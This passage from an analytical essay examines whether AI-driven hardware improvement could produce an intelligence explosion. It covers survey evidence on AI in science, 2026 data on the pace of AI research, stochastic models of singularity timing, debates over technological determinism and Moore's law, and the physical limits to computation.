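The effect in other sciences is less dramatic. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work about 20% faster. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Many scientists now seem to complain that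 nature slows their research, unlike the companies Loosemore and Goertzel described in 2011.

The survey measures what scientists believe about their own work, not how fast they make discoveries. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI. A backlog can also grow while testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 12 hypotheses a year and test 10. If AI raises these numbers to 24 and 15, the laboratory tests 50% more, but its backlog grows by nine a year instead of two.

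Checking AI output uses up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, said that robots can so far do only a limited range of real experiments, mostly in chemistry.

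Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the study's estimate that current AI roughly doubles research output in computational fields, while laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would rise 15- to 16-fold if AI did everything except the physical work. The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts.

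A 16-fold ceiling on the speedup is high because these fields involve little physical work. By Amdahl's law, it would mean that faster computing leaves only about 6% of the original time unshortened. The stages after design took about 60% of the time for OpenAI's chip Jalapeño.

### The pace of AI research itself

Faster computing should speed up AI research more than laboratory science, because AI experiments run on computers, but less than mathematics, because those experiments need a lot of computing power. The evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret because every company measures something different.

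In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

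However, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These two statements are compatible. The index measures what the models can do, whatever the cause. If AI research gets harder over time, as chip research did, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That help may also have grown more important in the weeks between the statements. But Kavukcuoglu gave a judgement rather than a measurement, and he runs a company that sells AI.

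OpenAI's published figures seem to show a large acceleration in the improvement of its models' pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

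The cause of the fast improvement is unclear. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing the research. OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved its problems and applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas, using computing power it already had. This would explain a sudden jump. It would also mean that the fast improvement will end when the backlog runs out, whereas it should continue if AI is doing more of the research.

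Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful for research. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

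Capability indices don't show the same break as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output. This resembles Hutter's point about programs that give better answers with more computing power. A model that makes good use of a long chain of reasoning can turn extra speed into better research, and this won't show in its pretraining loss.

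The indices have accelerated at other times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on one index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People attributed only the later change to help from AI agents. Nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may simply reflect when each company began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the acceleration came from a new method that people developed, and it is little evidence of whether AI produces knowledge faster.

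Neither Google DeepMind's index nor OpenAI's loss can be used to test W' = V. A test would require holding the methods and human staff constant, varying the speed of the computers and measuring the resulting discoveries. The evidence from AI research is therefore much weaker than the evidence from comparing mathematics with laboratory science, which clearly differ in how people check results.

### Which parts of chip research speed up

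Chip research includes work of both kinds. The table sorts its main parts by how engineers find out whether an idea works.

| Part of chip research | How engineers check a result | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit logic | Formal proof, or simulation against a specification | Mathematics |
| Architecture | Simulated chips running real programs | Mathematics |
| Layout and timing | Calculation from the factory's rules and measurements | Mathematics, once the process exists |
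| New transistors and materials | Simulation, then test wafers | Laboratory science |
| Raising the yield | Measurements on many wafers from the actual factory | Laboratory science |
| Reliability | Running sample chips hot for weeks | Laboratory science |
| New lithography machines | Building and testing prototypes | Laboratory science |

For the first three rows, W' = V is a reasonable approximation. Engineers can already prove that two circuit descriptions are equivalent, just as mathematicians can check a proof in Lean. AI agents have also designed small processors within hours in this area. But a proof doesn't catch errors in the specification itself.

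For the other rows, nb sets the limit. Simulation can best replace test wafers for materials and structures that engineers have already measured thoroughly. Every verified model moves some work from the laboratory to the computer, as Anissimov expected. But researchers most need simulations for new manufacturing processes, which usually involve smaller features or unfamiliar materials. The old measurements no longer apply there, so simulations are least reliable.

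This split limits the feedback loop, because the gains from better design soon run out without new manufacturing processes, which depend on experiments. Moravec's model misses this difference because it combines design and manufacturing in a single quantity, W. A model with separate quantities for each would probably show rapid improvement after each new process, then a wait for the next one.

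## What the argument assumes about determinism

Determinism can mean that thinking is a physical process that a computer can carry out, that progress follows a fixed law, or that better hardware will come whatever people choose. The hardware argument requires something close to the assumption about thinking. It doesn't require a fixed law of progress, although in Moravec's equations computing speed follows one exact path and becomes infinite on one exact date. The feedback loop also depends on people's choices more than those equations suggest.

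### Whether a computer can do the thinking

To simplify his discussion, Hutter assumes that a computer could simulate everything in nature, but he adds that this assumption is "seldom essential" and could be weakened.

A process is deterministic if its present state fixes its future, and computable if some program can work out what it does. It can have either property without the other. Whether a computer program eventually stops is fixed in each case, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for all programs. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but a program with a source of random numbers can produce throws with the same statistics.

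The argument does not require strict determinism. The hardware loop needs programs that can do research about as well as people. If chance plays a part in human creativity, programs can use chance too, and many already do. Simulated annealing finds good chip layouts by making random changes, and language models usually pick their next words partly at random.

Chalmers argues that computers could do the thinking. His first argument is that the brain consists of parts that behave and interact according to laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it, and the simulation would be an AI. The simulation would only have to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. His second argument, which doesn't require copying a brain, is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should in principle be able to produce it much faster.

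More direct evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents running on ordinary computers designed small processors and proved new theorems. Some research is therefore clearly computable. Other parts may not be, and several philosophers have argued that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do.

### Quantum effects in the brain

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human thought relies on quantum processes that no computer can simulate. His claim requires processes that don't follow any algorithm, which goes beyond ordinary quantum randomness. A computer can simulate that randomness by using quantum theory to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes and then choosing one at random, although the calculation may take impossibly long for a large system.

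Chalmers replies that an intelligence explosion does not require an AI to be a computational system. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build artificial devices that use the same quantum processes. Loosemore and Goertzel also think that a quantum basis for human intelligence is unlikely to be a significant obstacle.

Chalmers' reply is a better defense of Good's argument than of the hardware loop. If research depended on special quantum devices, engineers would have to speed up those devices, as well as increase calculations per second, to make the researchers faster. We can't infer from the history of computer chips how quickly engineers could speed up the devices.

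The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objects more generally that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that does what no ordinary computer can do, and that humans already are such machines. Chalmers answers that there is plenty of room for greater intelligence among ordinary computers. If human minds are computable, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within that class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near its upper end. If they are not, nature must contain non-computable processes, and an AI that could observe and manipulate those processes might build a machine that uses them.

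That leaves the view that something non-physical affects the brain and can't be imitated. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, doubt that a simulated brain would have a mind at all. Whether it would is important for other questions about AI, but not for the hardware loop, because a chip works equally well whether or not its designer was conscious.

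### Chaos

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones. If the brain is chaotic, a simulation of a particular engineer would soon have different thoughts from the original, however accurate it was at the start. But the feedback loop only requires the simulation to be as good at engineering as the original, and it can be that without having the same thoughts. Similarly, climate models can reproduce typical summers without predicting the weather on a given day.

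Chaos could still limit what researchers learn from faster computers. If the errors in a forecast double every day, extending the forecast by ten days requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise, which a faster computer can't supply. Extra speed therefore soon stops helping research that depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail.

Chip engineers can avoid most of this unpredictability. A digital circuit restores each signal to a clear 0 or 1 at every step, so small disturbances die out instead of growing. Some manufacturing steps involve turbulent gases, but there the engineers mainly need averages over many events, which are much easier to predict than single events.

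### An explosion with a random date

The equations for the loop are deterministic, but real discoveries come at irregular times. In October 2026, Li and colleagues examined what happens to the singularity if improvements arrive at random.

Their model concerns AI software, but the mathematics is the same for hardware. Each improvement multiplies capability, A, by some factor above 1. The wait for the next one is random, with an average proportional to 1/A^(p−1), where p is the growth exponent. If p is above 1, the average wait shortens as capability grows. The waits are memoryless, so a long wait so far doesn't make an improvement any more likely tomorrow.

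The threshold is the same as without luck. If the returns ratio r is above 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time with certainty, and if r is 1 or less, it never does. This holds for improvements of any size, as long as the sizes are independent and follow a single distribution. If all improvements are the same size and r is above 1, the average waits shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite, like the sum in Yudkowsky's series. Bad luck can lengthen individual waits but can't make the total infinite. When r is 1 or less, the average waits don't shrink, so infinitely many of them add up to an infinite time.

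If progress is partly random, the model gives a range of possible dates for infinite capability instead of a single date. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Chan and colleagues' estimates for AI software. Capability initially grows at a pace that would double it every 4.5 months if the pace stayed constant. Without randomness, capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. When progress is random, the date depends on how large each improvement is.

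| Effect of each improvement | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Average time left when an observer could detect acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles capability | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 0.3 months |

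Equations that leave out luck are a good guide if progress consists of hundreds of small improvements, because good and bad luck cancel out. If progress consists of a few large improvements, the date depends heavily on when the first few happen to arrive.

The last column assumes an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and only has to choose between steady growth and one particular rate of acceleration. With a 5% risk of error, this observer needs to see 130 improvements if each is 1%, but only nine if each is a doubling. Nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, and by then the process is nearly over. A real observer knows much less and would probably notice the acceleration later.

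The same method applies to Yudkowsky's series. If the doublings arrive at random, with average waits of 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, the singularity still comes after four years on average, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 8.4 years. The lower end is too early for real hardware, because memoryless waits allow a doubling to arrive in the first week, and no chip project can finish that quickly. The upper end is more believable, since projects do get stuck for years.

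### Why the forecast doesn't get sharper

As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time left. This is because the process that remains after each improvement is a copy of the whole on a shorter timescale, with the same proportions.

If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left before the singularity is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When doublings take a month, for example, the singularity is probably between two and seven months away. The doubling time is therefore a better guide for preparation than a calendar date. A response that takes a year to prepare has to begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In Li and colleagues' example, doublings take 4.5 months at the start, so it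 would already be too late to have that chance.

These results assume that the returns ratio, r, is known. In fact nobody knows it, and this adds more uncertainty about the date than luck does. Li and colleagues take one published estimate, with a 90% interval for r of about 0.7 to 2.1, and calculate the dates it implies without any luck. Under that estimate, there is a 74% chance that r is above 1 and growth leads to a singularity. In those cases, the median time to the singularity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

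The average time to the singularity is infinite, even counting only the cases in which it is certain to come. If r is barely above 1, the singularity can be centuries away, and these very late dates are just likely enough to make the average infinite. An "expected date" is therefore a poor summary of beliefs about the singularity's timing, and the median is better.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) had already added randomness to a model with a singularity, but he wanted to explain the past. He fitted his model to estimates of world economic output over about 12,000 years. Output in his model can fall as well as rise, whereas every change in Li and colleagues' model is an improvement. His median date for infinite output was 2047, which he took as a sign that the economy is unstable in the long run, not as a literal forecast. Neither model needs a deterministic law to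 produce a singularity. But Roodman estimated his growth exponent from an economy run by people, so it is weak evidence about what machine researchers would do.

A fixed delay rules out a singularity, as in Ord's analysis, and Li and colleagues prove that this also holds for the random model. Growth is still extremely fast in the version without randomness. With a three-month delay and the same software estimates, the number of doublings achieved so far itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run.

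A random model with known rules also leaves out a deeper kind of uncertainty. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel argue that so many factors interact in an intelligence explosion that even the tiniest could turn out to limit its speed or set it off. They think an explosion is probable, but they say some uncertainty is irreducible and warn against conclusions that seem too firm. This is good advice for anyone who uses these equations to predict when an explosion will happen.

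### Laws of progress

The equations for the loop also leave out people's decisions. In them, knowledge automatically leads to faster computers, although somebody has to want the computers, pay for them and be allowed to build them. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives changes in society.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, comes close to this view. He describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage creates the more capable methods that produce the next. He writes that even a disaster such as an asteroid impact ends up deepening the order that evolution has built. When one technology approaches its limits, pressure builds for another, and research on it attracts funding. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and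 by then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

Kurzweil's law depends on people's choices, since inventors and investors have to respond to the pressure. He assumes that enough of them always will. This is plausible while better computers are profitable and legal, but it is an assumption about people and markets. The comparison with evolution doesn't support it, because natural selection doesn't depend on anyone's decision to continue.

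Journalists have drawn stronger conclusions. The Japan Times' *Don't underestimate the power of Moore's Law* (2015) calls the law "a quiet rebuke to those who think we control our destiny". The researcher Ilkka Tuomi thinks such readings reflect people's beliefs more than facts about chips. In a passage that citta437 (2008) posted as *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*, he writes that the law gave people a "deceptively exact way" to express a belief in technological determinism.

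Most historians of technology reject determinism. According to *Technology and the Production of Difference*, a device such as television seems inevitable to people who look only at the consumers who bought it, but historians also study the inventors, entrepreneurs and marketers, who could have acted differently. Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, argued that historians had dismissed determinism too quickly. Chip density had risen at a steady rate for four decades, through recessions and political upheavals, and that steadiness is hard to explain if society controls the pace of technology.

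The economist Robert Heilbroner had proposed a compromise long before, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argues that technologies appear in a roughly fixed order. Several people often make the same invention at about the same time, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Inventors need the skills of their time as well as its knowledge. For example, a steam engine requires accurate metalworking, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder.

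Even if technologies arrive in a fixed order, the pace can vary. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine about 1,700 years before steam drove factories. Engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then England, but neither the government nor buyers showed enough interest. The system succeeded in America, which had government support and expensive labour. Heilbroner thinks a society's institutions and incentives affect how much it invents and what it uses the inventions for.

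This distinction matters because the hardware loop argument is about pace. Even if 2nm chips had to come after 3nm chips, we wouldn't know whether the next step would take two years or twenty.

### Moore's law as a target

The steadiness that impressed Ceruzzi has another explanation. Misa (2019), in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies drew up joint "roadmaps", first nationally and then internationally, which specified the exact dimensions of future chips. Each company then worked toward the same targets as its competitors, and they coordinated their research for three decades.

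Mollick adds in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) that the law looks steadier than it was because people kept changing it. Moore's original version was about the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, which had been doubling every year. Adding components made each one cheaper until defects ruined too many chips. By 1975, Moore was attributing the growth to finer lines, larger chips and cleverer design.

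When Moore lengthened the doubling time that year, he expected the slowdown to come by 1980, once a new kind of memory chip used space so efficiently that better design could add little more density. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown began almost at once, at the rate Moore had predicted but earlier than he expected. By the early 1980s, people were applying the law specifically to memory chips, the densest available, and leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the curve.

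If companies took two years over each doubling partly because they were following the roadmap, then two years doesn't measure how much work a doubling needs. Yudkowsky's argument assumes it does, since it turns "every two years" into "every two years of work". A doubling could need less work than that if companies held back because their suppliers weren't ready, or more if the shared target made them spend more than they otherwise would have. The steep rise in research spending on chips suggests that the target did raise their spending.

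A target can't fully explain the industry's progress. The industry would have liked clock speeds to keep rising after the early 2000s, and it would like transistors to shrink faster now. Companies could meet the roadmap for decades because it was physically possible and customers paid for it. In a hardware loop run by machines, people could set a more ambitious target, but the machines would still have to find a way to meet it.

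### Hanson's charge against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson used the word determinism for a different assumption. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate, he accuses Yudkowsky of thinking that one kind of cause largely determines how fast the world's capabilities grow. Yudkowsky had argued that history speeds up when something improves the process that makes improvements. As Hanson reads him, Yudkowsky thinks the largest jumps come from a new process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or AI that can redesign itself. Improvements to an existing process, such as sex in biology or writing and science among humans, come next, and ordinary inventions matter least.

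Hanson tests this ranking against history. The ranking predicts that the arrival of humans with culture sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, but he finds that the three changes were of similar size. Writing probably did not cause agriculture, since few early farmers could write and writing didn't help them farm. He thinks people could settle in one place once they had learned enough about plants and animals. He also doubts that scientific thinking caused the Industrial Revolution, since it had appeared many times before without much effect. He guesses that the cause was networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

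The evidence is thin, especially for the earliest period. Hanson also uses the fossil record, where the arrival of human culture is hard to notice next to events such as the appearance of the first cells. Commenters objected that humans left very visible traces, including the disappearance of large animals from North America.

Still, Hanson's criticism applies to the hardware loop, which assumes that the speed of the researchers determines how fast technology improves. If progress depends more on how many specialists, suppliers and customers work together, faster thinking at one point in the network would have less effect. Hanson also notes that the ability to redesign oneself doesn't bring the wisdom to do it well.

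Hanson thinks fast growth is possible. By his estimates, which Hutter quotes, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. If machine intelligence brings a similar change, the economy could double every month or even every week. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about what causes such jumps than about whether another one is possible.

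### Choosing to slow down

Chalmers's argument explicitly allows for choice. He concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", such as disasters, active prevention and disinclination, where people or machines could build more intelligent systems but decide not to. Both Hutter and Chalmers consider disinclination the most likely way for an explosion to fail, although Hutter adds that it is not very likely.

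Hutter suspects that a singularity may already be unavoidable. Resisting market forces is politically difficult, as the slow progress of climate negotiations shows, and he thinks preventing faster computers would be harder than preventing AI research. He compares society to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engines. He says that whether society has passed the point of no return depends on how much free will one attributes to people and society.

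Li and colleagues' model gives some idea of how much effort it would take to prevent a singularity if the owners of AI researchers diverted some of them from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. To prevent it, the share has to grow with capability. With their estimates for software, growth slows to exponential if the share is 47% when capability is ten times today's and 85% when it is a thousand times. Applying the same formula to hardware, with a returns ratio of 5, gives 84% and 99.6%. A loop with returns that strong would be very hard to restrain by diverting researchers.

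Governments can also control who uses advanced chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule affects which researchers can use existing chips, and so where the loop can run, though it doesn't stop anyone from designing a better chip. Chips are easier to control this way than software because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The loop therefore needs these companies and their governments to keep cooperating, at least until machines can build chip factories themselves.

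## How much room physics leaves

Even if nobody restrains the hardware loop, physics limits how far it can go. The ultimate limits are more than twenty orders of magnitude above present computers, but chips of the present kind can probably improve by only about two orders of magnitude, or seven doublings.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 before the erasure is certainly 0 afterwards. But the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere. It usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each bit is

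E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. According to figures that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, switching a logic gate takes 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum, and sending a bit across a chip takes about 200 million times.

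Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but the refrigerator needs energy too. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes a bit made of a tiny whirlpool of current at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. The experimenters could only push the whirlpool back and forth in a steady rhythm, which isn't erasure in Landauer's sense, so they estimated the energy for erasure numerically. Their estimate was within a factor of ten of the limit at that temperature. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the factor at about five and warns that refrigeration greatly reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

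The Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin is 71 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 70 joules to remove one joule of heat. The bit's heat and the refrigerator's work together come to five times the room-temperature limit again, so cooling can't bring the total energy below that limit. This is still far less energy than an ordinary gate uses, though a computer would also need logic and wires as efficient as this one bit.

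### Operations and memory in a kilogram

Energy also limits the number of operations per second. Hans Bremermann proposed such a limit in the 1960s. A mass m contains the energy mc², and quantum theory relates energy to frequency through Planck's constant, h. This gives a maximum of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram.

Critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem instead, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000). A logical operation has to move part of the computer from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is h divided by 2π. The maximum is therefore

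2E/πħ operations per second,

or 5.4 × 10^50 for a kilogram, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

To reach this limit, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's output. Lloyd therefore also considers ordinary matter. If each of the roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored a bit and took part in 10^15 operations a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations a second.

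OpenAI's Jalapeño chip performs about 10^16 low-precision operations a second. If each operation consists of a thousand elementary steps, and the chip with its packaging weighs a kilogram, its speed is 21 orders of magnitude below the limit for ordinary matter and over 31 below the ultimate one. Lloyd ended his article, in sentences quoted by Clark (2000), by putting the gap at 40 orders of magnitude for the computers of that time. Moore's law would have closed it in 250 years, but Lloyd thought the law highly unlikely to last that long.

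The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can store at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

For one kilogram and a radius of one metre, this is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. The bound is usually very loose. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of energy in a one-litre volume could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, about eleven orders of magnitude below the bound for that volume. A black hole would reach the bound exactly, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would store only 4 × 10^16 bits, about as much as 5,000 one-terabyte drives.

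Sandberg concludes that such limits rule out infinite storage but little else. They rule out the infinite knowledge in Moravec's equations, but knowledge in those equations is only the logarithm of computing speed, so a limit on speed would matter long before a limit on memory.

### The speed of light

A civilization that runs out of room on one planet can expand into space, but no faster than light. After time t, it can have reached a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3. If resources are spread evenly, the number of computers can then grow no faster than the cube of time.

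Cubic growth is slower than any of the curves in the hardware models, because each doubling takes 26% of the time since the expansion began. After a century, a doubling takes 26 years, and after a thousand years it takes 260. The growth exponent p is ⅔ for cubic growth, compared with 1 for exponential growth. Ord points out that our galaxy has about 200 billion stars and our solar system only one, so a superintelligence that needed a galaxy's resources would have to wait a very long time for them.

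The speed of light also limits computing inside a chip. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, completes 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in each cycle. With a clock a thousand times faster, light would travel 0.16 millimetres per cycle, so distant parts of a chip could no longer exchange data within a cycle. Designers would have to keep each step of a calculation within a tiny area, or run more steps in parallel with a slower clock.

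This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on faster researchers. If most future gains come from parallel computing, they will make it easier to add researchers than to speed them up.

### The limit for the present kind of chip

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient it could become if engineers optimized it as far as possible. They added the energy that an operation uses in transistors to the energy it uses in wires:

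E = QN + CLNV².

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches, which also stands in for the number of wires that need charging. C is a wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds at a given voltage), L is the average wire length and V, in this formula only, is the voltage.

| Quantity | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | A reliable switch needs more than Landauer's minimum |
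| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, or one with control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre | Up to ten times better than today |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Depends on how far transistors can shrink |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Lower voltages make switching unreliable |

Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each combination. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They interpret this as a 50% chance that improvements stop before that point. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

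Wires are probably a tighter limit than transistors. Shrinking a transistor can reduce the energy it uses, but the capacitance of a given length of wire barely changed from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which delays signals.

The estimate is from 2023, but the newest chips still seem to be far below it. Jalapeño performs about 1.9 × 10^13 low-precision operations per joule. If these are four-bit operations, that is about 1/250 of the central estimate. The gap looks larger than for the older H100 because Ho and colleagues assumed that a four-bit operation needs only a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while actual chips save less than that.

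Transistors are approaching the limit slowly. IBM presented a sub-1-nanometre technology in June 2026. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area as IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021 and is up to 70% more energy-efficient. It could reach the market within about five years. If efficiency rose by 70% every five years, it would double every six and a half years and improve 207-fold in about 50 years, though better chip design would shorten this.

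The energy limit also restricts how much computing a dollar can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip were free, buyers would get 11 times as much computing for their money. If efficiency also rose 207-fold, they would get about 2,300 times as much, or 11 doublings. At the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, one doubling every 1.7 years, that would take about 19 years. After that, computing could get cheaper only if electricity did or if engineers moved beyond the technology in the estimate.

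This last condition matters because the estimate leaves out optical and analog computing, carbon nanotubes, processors that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing. It gives a good idea of how far the present kind of chip can go, but not of the limits of computers in general.

### Orders of magnitude for each loop

Forethought roughly estimated how much room for improvement is left in each of its three feedback loops. For chips, it expects about two orders of magnitude of improvement from the current paradigm, which agrees with Ho and colleagues, and about six in total if engineers approach Landauer's limit.

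| Source of additional computing | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, current paradigm | 2 | 7 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 20 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| Still more chips, with all the Sun's energy | a further 9 | 30 |
| Better software | 12 | 40 |

The second row includes the first, so better chips and more chips together could supply 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and 20 with all the Sun's energy. The difference of nine arises because the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The additional chips would only increase the number of computers, without making any single computer faster.

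The figure of six orders of magnitude for better chips looks optimistic for ordinary computing. If each four-bit operation erases 30 bits, the lowest number of switches in Ho and colleagues' range, Landauer's limit allows about 600,000 times as many operations per joule as Jalapeño performs, which is close to six orders of magnitude. If each operation erases 3,000 bits, the limit allows only 6,000 times as many. In both cases, making the switches reliable would reduce the possible gain by one or two orders of magnitude. Engineers could recover some of that loss with circuits that erase fewer bits.

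A millionfold improvement in chips might also change AI less than one might expect. On Forethought's scale, it equals only about two jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the three other input combinations, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes the first two of its three inputs through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and applying the gate again restores the original values.

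A computer made of such gates would soon fill its memory with intermediate results. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this in 1973. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is in its original state. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing their steps and removing every sign of their visit. The method takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory, but the computer never has to erase the intermediate results.

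Reversible logic saves energy only if the electronics can recover it. An ordinary chip changes voltages abruptly and loses nearly all the energy it stores in its wires and transistors. Adiabatic circuits change voltages gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply for reuse. Slower changes lose less energy. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, halving the speed of an adiabatic circuit roughly halves the energy lost per operation.

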